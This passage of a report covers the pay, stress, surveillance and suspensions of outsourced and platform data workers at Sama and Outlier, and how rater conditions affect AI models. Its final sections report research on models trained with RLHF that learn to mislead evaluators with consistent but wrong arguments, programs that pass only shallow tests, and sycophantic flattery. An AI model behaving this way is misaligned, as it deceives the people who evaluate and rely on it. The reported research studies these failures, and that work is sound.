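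Some of the causes could still be the same. A labeller classifying a violent passage must read it closely, and a quota leaves little time to recover before the next one. In the questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues, 86% of those who answered a question about problems at work reported high emotional stress, and 75% reported a lack of psychological support. Those answers, too, came almost entirely from moderators. WageIndicator's respondents did a wider range of data work, and six in ten called it mentally exhausting. However, exhaustion is different from trauma, and long hours and fear of losing the job may explain much of it.

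### The care that firms offered

Sama told Perrigo its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. The workers said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to produce. Two said Sama had offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Both sides could be describing the same policy, because a right to counselling does little for workers who will miss a target if they use it. Later complaints to Fairwork about unpaid counselling sessions support this reading. Sama has since agreed to pay for that time and has added work-related mental illness to its policy on illness and injury.

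Pay can also discourage workers from turning down harmful material. On the OpenAI project, the bonus for explicit content made up almost 30% of a junior labeller's monthly pay. OpenAI believed that workers could refuse tasks without a penalty, but anyone who left the project would presumably have lost the bonus. Extra pay for unpleasant work is fair in principle, but a firm could make refusal a real choice by continuing to pay the bonus for some time after a worker asks to move.

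Symptoms can continue after the job ends. When Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, it offered the affected staff 12 months of mental health support, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some were still seeking redress more than three years later. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that a group of former moderators in Nairobi say the work left them with lasting psychological harm.

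### Who is responsible for the workers

OpenAI and Meta both treated the workers as Sama's responsibility, but a client can control much of an outsourced worker's day. Tech Policy Press interviewed a woman it calls Grace, who worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. on Sama's contract with Meta. She clocked in with a biometric check, and Sama's software recorded her attendance. She said that Meta's own system also tracked everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks. This is only one worker's account, but if it is accurate, Meta could see how hard Sama's staff were working even though it did not employ them.

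In 2021, Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that included OpenAI, published guidance for developers on using such influence well. According to Muldoon and colleagues' summary of the guidance, developers should choose suppliers on ethical grounds, set suitable prices and payment terms, design tasks with workers in mind and give workers a direct line of communication. OpenAI said that Sama managed pay and mental health, which suggests that OpenAI left at least part of this to its supplier.

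It can also be hard to find out which companies are involved. Of the 17 firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped, six have headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe, and most serve North American and European clients. Some describe their business only as "call centre services", and their staff may label data and moderate posts under contracts for customer service representatives. Firms also change their names, and some hire remote workers in Africa without opening an office there. A worker who wants to complain may not know which developer ordered the work, and the developer's customers are even less likely to find out.

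### Dependence on one client

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, according to Vota, and later also used it to moderate Facebook posts. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating, ending a $3.9 million contract and about 200 jobs. The campaign group Foxglove said the moderation work moved to Majorel, a firm based in Luxembourg. A director of Foxglove told TIME that workers there reported no proper mental health support and base pay of about half of Sama's. The questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues does not clearly confirm the lower pay. Majorel's workers complained of low pay slightly less often than Sama's did, though only about a dozen Majorel workers took part.

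Sama still depended on Meta after leaving moderation because it labelled AI data for the company, as WHIO reported. On 16 April 2026 it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. In Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work. Fairwork had counted just over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya in 2025, so the redundancies affected roughly a third of its workforce there.

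The decision followed the Swedish reports about the smart glasses in February. Grace said managers had blamed those reports for the loss of the contract. Meta said it was ending its work with Sama because "they don't meet our standards", according to the news site The Slop. Whatever the full reason, the workers who had to watch the recordings were among those most exposed to the consequences. The OpenAI contract had also ended soon after bad publicity. In the questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues, 83% of respondents feared reprisals for speaking up. The lost contracts gave workers a further reason to stay silent, because publicity can lead a client to leave instead of paying for better conditions.

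Leaving a supplier is not necessarily wrong, since a client could also be criticised for staying with one that mistreats people. But if Meta had wanted to protect workers, it could have set conditions for renewing the contract or paid for a long notice period. Pidoux and colleagues cite research that found outsourcing firms can improve working conditions when clients demand it.

A sudden mass layoff is also harder on workers than ordinary turnover. Vota points out that the trial that found higher earnings among people referred to Sama's jobs took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract. People who left in those years did so one at a time, but in April 2026 more than a thousand people with similar experience started looking for work at once. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry do not value what he has learned.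 The Data Labelers Association said that many of the dismissed workers planned to try task platforms or leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. Other Kenyan outsourcing firms also rely on a few global technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*, so mass layoffs could happen again.

In April Sama promised the dismissed workers counselling and help with the transition, and said it would continue to label data and evaluate models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. On 9 November *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down its operations and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. Sama blamed lawsuits. The loss of the Meta contract probably weakened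 it as well, but how much each contributed is not public.

Sama's liquidation means it can no longer provide counselling to former workers, and anyone with a claim against it has to compete with other creditors for what remains. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, had already objected that outsourcing leaves workers able to pursue only the contractor, not the company that benefits from their work. Ngugi reports that the organisation wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. Compensation may now depend largely on whether Meta is also responsible, which former moderators are asking Kenya's courts to decide.

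## Task platforms: piece pay, monitoring and lost accounts

Many of Sama's dismissed workers planned to look for work on task platforms, which let people choose their own hours. These platforms generally pay per finished task, so workers aren't paid for time spent waiting, learning the rules or redoing an answer. Sama paid its staff a monthly salary while a client's contract lasted.

Outlier is one of the largest platforms for raters. Scale AI, an American supplier of training data in which Meta owns a 49% stake, launched it in 2023. Scale also ran an older platform called Remotasks. Outlier's workers write prompts, and rank and correct chatbots' answers, for clients that include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

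The privacy group noyb puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000 in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Outlier's general manager told AlgorithmWatch that "tens of thousands" of people had earned money on the platform in the previous year, according to *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation based on more than 50 interviews with data workers. The figures come from different dates, but the gap suggests that many people sign up and get little or no work.

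### Joining a platform

Workers often find these platforms through advertisements. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes social media campaigns that promised up to $30 or $40 an hour on Outlier. Mindrift, a rival platform, advertised more than 5,770 jobs in four months of 2025, while many people who had already joined waited weeks or months for a task (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Platforms have little reason to stop recruiting when work is short, because idle workers cost them almost nothing and a large pool helps them finish clients' orders quickly.

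New workers on Outlier have to prove their identity to Persona, an identity-checking company that collects images of an official document and a video of the worker's face. Scale says it needs these checks to prevent fraud, which does happen on platforms. Rahman and Sultana found that some Bangladeshi freelancers, most of whom used general freelance websites, posed as Americans with borrowed documents and software that hid their location. Differences in pay between countries encourage this. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that tasks that paid him $20 paid $450 overseas.

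Workers then take tests and training, often without pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, run by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America. Of those who answered, 53% were not paid for time spent on qualifying tests. Among self-employed contractors, 56% were not paid for training. One worker who had used several platforms, including Outlier, said people could pass a test and still get no tasks.

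AlgorithmWatch describes John, from Brighton in England, who joined Outlier before starting a doctorate in literature. He started at $15 an hour, slightly above the British minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned at most $11.25 for each hour he put in. He spent two of the unpaid hours preparing for a project that never started.

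### Waiting for tasks and racing the timer

Outlier releases tasks in batches to many workers at once, and a worker has to click on a task to claim it. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will appear, and Outlier does not pay them to wait. A worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks sometimes came at about 1 a.m., and that the tasks were gone by morning. Some people stayed up all night to claim them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in Michigan, described leaving her computer on and starting at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared.

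A timer runs while the worker completes a task. Clara (a pseudonym), who spent two years on Outlier, told Carrer that she rushed from one to the next because other workers would take the tasks if she didn't. Workers interviewed for a study by DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, said that they usually had about 20 minutes for a task and that Outlier halved the pay if they went over.

The rules vary between projects. Some workers told AlgorithmWatch that they could keep working past the time limit at a lower rate, but that they got nothing if the extra time ran out too. An American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other before time ran out, and faced losing all the pay for the task.

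On another Outlier project, a worker had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. This rule moves part of the client's risk to the worker. The better a developer has protected its model, the harder it is to get paid for testing it, even though the developer also learns something useful from failed attempts.

Bonuses add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for DiPLab, says workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. His account appears in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. To earn the bonus, a worker would have to finish a task about every seven minutes without sleeping. At 20 minutes each, 200 tasks would take almost 67 hours, so workers could meet the target only if the tasks were much shorter.

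### Review and payment

Platforms check finished work with software, gold tasks and human reviewers. Reviewers do not always know more than the people they judge. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without that expertise had marked down one of the worker's answers. Workers could appeal, but managers often advised them to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead. The platform then does not have to pay someone qualified to reread the answer, but the worker never learns whether the original mark was right.

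Many workers also don't know what standard they have to meet. Only 14% of the American respondents found the rules for staying in good standing completely clear. One worker asked how anyone could improve without knowing why a task had failed.

Workers may not be paid for work they complete. Fairwork assessed 16 platforms for remote work in 2025, and Allwork.Space's *Report finds widespread worker exploitation in online gig economy* (2025) reports that nearly a third of the workers said they had gone unpaid for completed work. Only four platforms could show that workers consistently earned at least the local minimum wage after costs. The assessment also covered design and other freelance work, so its figures are not for raters alone.

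Even approved pay can take more than a month to arrive. An Egyptian who worked on Microsoft's platform UHRS told Raymond and colleagues that the intermediary Clickworker held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. The worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to move it to a bank card. In the same study, 120 people said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

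### Effective hourly pay

An advertised rate leaves out most of these costs, but effective hourly pay includes them. For piece pay,

effective hourly pay = (pay per task × share of tasks accepted) / (working hours per task + unpaid hours per task).

Suppose a platform offers $5 for a task that it says takes 30 minutes, an apparent rate of $10 an hour. The task actually takes 45 minutes, the worker spends another 15 unpaid minutes waiting and reading instructions, and reviewers reject one task in ten.

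| What the calculation includes | Calculation | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised time | $5 / 0.5 hours | $10.00 |
| The time the task really takes | $5 / 0.75 hours | $6.67 |
| Unpaid waiting and reading as well | $5 / 1 hour | $5.00 |
| Rejected tasks as well | $5 × 0.9 / 1 hour | $4.50 |

In this example, the optimistic time estimate lowers effective pay the most. If the platform also halved the pay when a task ran over 30 minutes, as Outlier's workers described, effective pay would fall to $2.25.

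Unpaid tests lower average hourly pay most when the work ends soon afterwards. Suppose the worker first spent three hours on tests, and the platform did not halve the pay. After 60 tasks, the worker would have earned $270 for 63 hours, or $4.29 an hour. If the project ended after six tasks, the worker would have earned $27 for nine hours, or $3 an hour.

Fairwork found that 250 workers on five platforms popular with AI companies spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests, TIME reported in 2023. Including that time, their pay averaged $2.15 an hour. A 2022 study of workers in poorer countries, cited by AlgorithmWatch, put the unpaid share at about 34%. John's share was 25%. These samples are too different to give one reliable average, but in each, unpaid time reduced hourly pay by a quarter to a third.

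Three Outlier workers estimated their effective hourly pay at around $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany, each below the country's minimum wage. These are rough figures, and most workers may never make the calculation. Only 22 respondents to the American survey had done so, and about 16 of them concluded that they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

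### Monitoring the screen

Scale also monitors people while they work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Scale published in August 2026 about one of its tools. On some Outlier projects, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and can sometimes record video. The screenshots may include private messages or other browser tabs. Scale says it normally deletes them after seven days and that the tool does not use the webcam or microphone.

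Workers choose whether to turn on the tool. Those who refuse can't do paid sessions on projects that require it, but they can still take other work on Outlier if other projects have tasks.

Monitoring has legitimate uses. Clients want to keep unreleased products secret, and a platform that pays for time needs a way to check that the time was actually worked. It may also want to know whether a worker is pasting in a chatbot's answers. A screenshot every minute can help with all of these, but it also records much that has nothing to do with the job.

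### The five privacy complaints

On 27 October 2026, noyb, based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb sent two complaints to the Austrian authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns an individual Outlier worker. DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a group that investigates software on behalf of workers, supported the complaints.

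noyb first objects to trackers, small pieces of software that send information about a visitor to other companies. It alleges that while people worked, Outlier's website passed details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one of them, Fullstory, recorded cursor movements and typing. DiPLab found that the records could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.

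The complaints also challenge Persona's identity checks, which noyb calls invasive and says Outlier repeated without explanation. According to noyb, Scale never replied to four workers who requested their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires workers' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

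The same researchers contributed to DiPLab's report and noyb's complaints, so the two are not independent. But regulators can test much of the evidence themselves. The Dutch complaint includes a record of the connections a worker's computer made on 22 May 2026, and an inspector could log in to Outlier and make a similar record.

Scale's own privacy policy for Outlier supports part of noyb's description. According to Popular AI, the March 2026 policy allows Scale to share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. This does not show that the trackers sent everything noyb alleges, or that sending it was illegal, but it does mean regulators will probably have to decide what workers really agreed to and whether they were free to refuse.

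Scale's reasons also justify some tools better than others. A face check can stop someone from working under a borrowed name, but it is harder to see how sending details of a work session to an advertising network would prevent fraud or make payments more accurate. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

### Losing an account

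A platform can cut off a worker's income by suspending their account. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while the suspension lasted. Under its notice on screen monitoring, Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automatic detection, and in severe cases a single picture can be enough.

One former Outlier worker logged in and found the account suspended for breaking "community guidelines". The support team sent what looked like a standard reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored, which led the worker to suspect that software had flagged it by mistake. Another worker, in India, compared pairs of chatbot answers for about five hours a day over three days and earned between $20 and $30. Outlier then suspended the account, alleging a breach of its policy, and the worker told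 AlgorithmWatch, "I was paid nothing at all."

Even an accurate detector can produce many such cases. Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 workers cheat, and each month its software catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest workers. In the first month it flags 180 cheats and 98 honest workers, so more than a third of the people it flags are honest. If the mistakes are independent from month to month, the software will wrongly flag about 11% of honest workers at least once in a year.

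Platforms often refuse to explain suspensions because the explanation could help cheats avoid detection. Pawloski accepts that Mechanical Turk has to deal with scammers but says it should not "punish the good people to punish the bad people". A platform could keep its methods secret and still have a person review each suspension. When it closes an account, it could also pay for work it has already accepted, unless it has evidence that the worker earned the money by fraud.

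The threat of losing an account can also discourage workers from complaining. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that people who protested together against a pay cut "took a ban". Even workers with good records lose their work when a platform leaves their country, as happened when Scale closed Remotasks in Kenya in 2024.

### Pay in Egypt and the United States

Raymond and colleagues' survey in Egypt and the American survey differ in whom they reached as well as where they took place.

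| | Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | United States (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 639 complete responses and 308 partial ones | 160 responses, with 15 follow-up interviews |
| Date | May to September 2024 | April to July 2025 |
| How the researchers found them | Paid tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | Social media and workers' networks |
| Type of work | Platform work | Mostly jobs at outsourcing firms, with about a fifth self-employed |
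| Pay | Average of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month | Median of $15 an hour |
| Time | Average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms | Median of 29 paid hours a week |

The Egyptians' average monthly income from platforms was 40% of the national minimum wage of about $147. For a 40-hour week, that minimum works out to about 85 cents an hour, but the average platform worker earned more than that per hour. A shortage of paid tasks may therefore be as serious a problem for many of them as the pay rate.

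Earnings varied widely around the average. Almost half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had made more than $300. Many people's earnings also changed sharply from month to month. Three quarters depended on platforms to help pay their bills.

In the United States, self-employed contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. But contractors are more likely to do unpaid training, and they lack the legal right to a minimum wage. If a quarter of a contractor's time were unpaid, as John's was, $20.50 an hour would fall to about $15.40. Unpaid waiting can also lower employees' hourly earnings. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight without pay earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting, and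 only 30% said their employer paid them when there were no tasks.

Neither sample is representative, and the two are probably biased in different ways. The Egyptian study recruited people through paid tasks, so it could not reach anyone who had lost access to both platforms. The American survey began with union members and spread through workers' networks, and people with complaints may be more likely to respond to a survey shared this way. Its respondents worked for 28 companies, which is good evidence that the problems occur at many companies, but its percentages may be too high for American data workers as a whole.

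For its study of Outlier, DiPLab interviewed 35 workers in Europe. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30% less than the cost of living, according to Carrer. Most had university degrees and lived in expensive countries. This sample is too small to establish what Outlier's European workers typically earn, but it shows that some people rely on the platform for much more than pocket money.

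### What workers value

Money is the main reason people do this work. In Egypt, 83% of respondents said they did it mainly because they needed the money, and many also liked working from home. In Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana found that people in poorer communities regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job. Their study covers designers and web developers as well as data workers, so the prestige may not come from labelling data.

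American respondents valued remote work and flexible hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. Some had few alternatives. One rater on Google projects had caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid catching it again. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played and napped because her family could not afford childcare. About a third of respondents said they had a disability.

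People who work at home can still face obstacles. Only three of the 42 people with a disability who answered a further question had received an adjustment from their employer. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of the problems.

Flexibility is also more limited than advertisements suggest. Outlier workers can turn down work whenever they like, which matters to a student or a parent, but they cannot always find it when they want it. As Le Bonniec put it, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." Even so, one woman who told the researcher Mira Wallis about many difficulties with platform work added that "at the end of the day, I know that I'm free".

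Platforms could reduce unpaid waiting and still let workers choose their hours. Outlier, for example, could announce when it will release the next batch of tasks or let workers reserve tasks in advance, so they would have less reason to sit by the computer at night.

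## How raters' habits and working conditions affect the model

Ed Stackhouse warned Congress that rushed rating could make Google's chatbot dangerous, and the same worry applies to platforms where a timer and a piece rate reward speed. If poor conditions produce worse models, developers have a selfish reason to treat raters better. This depends on two links: poor conditions must make ratings less accurate, and less accurate ratings must make the model worse. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

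### Pay and accuracy

Higher pay does not reliably make the same person work more carefully. In two experiments that Mason and Watts ran on Mechanical Turk in 2009, workers who earned more per task did more tasks, but their work was no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the habit of judging a figure by comparison with one already seen. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less.

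A quota, which pays workers for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Outlier's bonus for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours is also a quota, but it is high enough to give workers a reason to rush.

Companies can also pay extra for good work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that such bonuses improved quality on some tasks. On those tasks, the exact standard that workers had to reach did not matter much. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers seem to have had a task that bonuses don't improve, as their bonus made little difference overall. It could persuade them to search for longer, but it didn't help them recognise a good source.

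Another experiment, *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, tied workers' pay to how well they predicted their fellow workers' answers, which made them more accurate than a control group. The method appeals to buyers because it needs no answer key, but it could reward raters for accepting plausible errors. A rater who looks up a dissertation title, finds that it is false and expects the others not to check would earn more by accepting it. Agreement scores create the same incentive if a platform uses them to decide who keeps an account. Munir and colleagues also found that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing money.

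These experiments, like DeepMind's test of bonuses, used people who had already signed up for short online tasks, so the results can't show whether higher wages would attract or keep better raters. Paying more to keep raters may well be worthwhile, since DeepMind's workers seem to have improved with practice.

### Careless ratings and borrowed ones

Many online workers are inattentive even when the pay is reasonable. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people through Prolific, at an average of $15 an hour, to choose between pairs of research summaries. Two of the items contained a hidden sentence telling them to click the left-hand button, and 158 people got at least one wrong. The researchers excluded these people, along with 11 who completed too few items and 18 who repeatedly answered in less than 40% of the time needed to read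 the text. That was 47% of their recruits, which they say is in line with earlier online studies.

Someone who skims can still form a sensible opinion, so some of the discarded ratings had value. But a developer without such checks would have trained on all of them. People who skim and choose whatever looks impressive do more damage than people who click at random, because they tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

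A worker in a hurry can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its verdict. A hidden instruction may not catch this, because a chatbot processes the whole text. The developer then pays for human judgement and unknowingly receives AI feedback. If the worker asks the chatbot to confirm a hunch, it may just agree. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 language models to choose between pairs of answers and then pressed them to change their choices. Among the 13 models with clean results, the median model switched in 91% of cases.

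People can also hold their preferences loosely enough to defend an answer they rejected. Wu had 50 paid participants compare chatbots' answers and explain their choices. Four times per participant, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer labeled as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

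Wu's experiment suggests that a company learns little about the quality of a rating by asking the rater to justify it afterwards. It does not show that people's original choices were wrong, because Wu made the swaps after they had chosen. Wu also did not vary pay or time, so we don't know whether tired or rushed raters would notice even fewer of the swaps.

### Stress as a possible source of bias

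Distressing work could also affect ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to practical advice. Colleagues who see the same material under the same managers might all develop this preference.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. Then

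rise in the overall share choosing the comforting answer = *f* × δ.

If *f* is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points, and a pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47. The comforting answer's reward is then about 0.12 higher than the other's. If the model gave each answer half the time before training, the comforting answer's share would rise to 56% with β at 0.5, or to 77% with β at 0.1.

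Shared conditions also reduce the value of a large workforce. If *N* raters work in groups of *n*, and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a group,

effective number of independent raters = *N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values of *f*, δ and ρ for illustration. They collected no data from raters, and the evidence of distress they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference comparison. They offer a hypothesis and a plan to test it. They define measures of comforting language, such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how often it does so before suggesting help, and propose trying these measures on three public versions of one model, taken from successive stages of its training.

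A positive result would show that the measures can detect differences between the versions, but not that raters' distress caused those differences. To test that, researchers would need companies' private records of what each rater saw and chose over time, or a controlled experiment on stress.

### How bad labels damage a reward model

Wu tested more directly what happens when bad ratings enter the training data. He took preference data published by Anthropic, reversed some of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. He then measured the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. The earlier worked example on random mistakes showed a similar effect.

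Reversing 10% of the labels did damage that barely showed in the usual check on a reward model, which is how often it correctly predicts people's choices. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Which labels were wrong mattered more. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest winners, most of the signal survived, but reversing the same number of close calls nearly destroyed it. Hurried raters are probably also most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

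Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed, which left no information in them, chose no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving. It had also learned to favour long answers.

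These were small models, and real raters do not make mistakes at random. Still, Wu shows that bad labels can do harm that routine checks miss. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, that went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release. According to Wu, fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

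It is harder to say how close real data comes to the danger point. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Some of that disagreement must reflect differences in taste, which better working conditions would not remove.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

Reversed labels only make the training signal noisier, but if raters consistently fall for certain kinds of wrong answer, a model could learn to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge models' answers from before and after RLHF.

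One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

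The raters were paid well. They earned $3 for each correct reading judgement, $1.50 for each incorrect one, and $9 for a confident, correct verdict on a program. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had worked them out without a time limit. For programming, the researchers used an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for reading and one for programming. For reading, they tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated their evaluators' habits instead. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore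 rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
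| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were still trying. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

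Wrong answers became harder to spot after RLHF. Before it, the reading model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and backed by selective quotations or invented statistics. The programs became more tangled, so the students relied on running tests instead of following the logic. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but tended to fail the evaluator's first test.

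### The challenge to that result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models did not receive the story at all. A model trained this way has little chance to learn which answer is right, but it can still earn a higher reward by arguing more persuasively.

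Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy did not. They then repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or other details also mattered.

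The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. However, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that training software often cuts texts short. They also said they had deliberately left the story out of the specialised reward model's input, because people with limited time cannot check a long article either.

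This defence has some merit, because a rater with no time to read the source can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, much like a reward model that never received the source. But the original paper presented its method as standard training without mentioning these choices, and a developer can avoid the problem by supplying the source. The programming result seems more reliable. The reward in that experiment imitated people's shallow tests rather than using their ratings, and the model learned to pass them.

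The study's time limits applied to the evaluators who judged the finished models, but not to the people whose verdicts trained the specialised reward model. So even if every result held up, the study would not show that rushed raters train worse models than unhurried ones.

### Flattery

Models also learn to tell people what they want to hear, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and paid raters contribute to it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's stated beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

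*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the mathematics. It considers prompts that imply a false belief, and measures how often the model agrees with it. Call that share *p*. Using the formula for the best solution to RLHF given earlier, the effect of a small amount of training is approximately

change in *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β.

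If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, the gap in average reward is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the share of responses that agree rises by about 8 percentage points. Even a small gap has an effect because it applies to every prompt of this kind. By the same formula, the model becomes less sycophantic if raters on average reward a correction more than agreement. Instructing raters to check the user's claim could therefore reverse the effect.

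Rewarding satisfaction can encourage other misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

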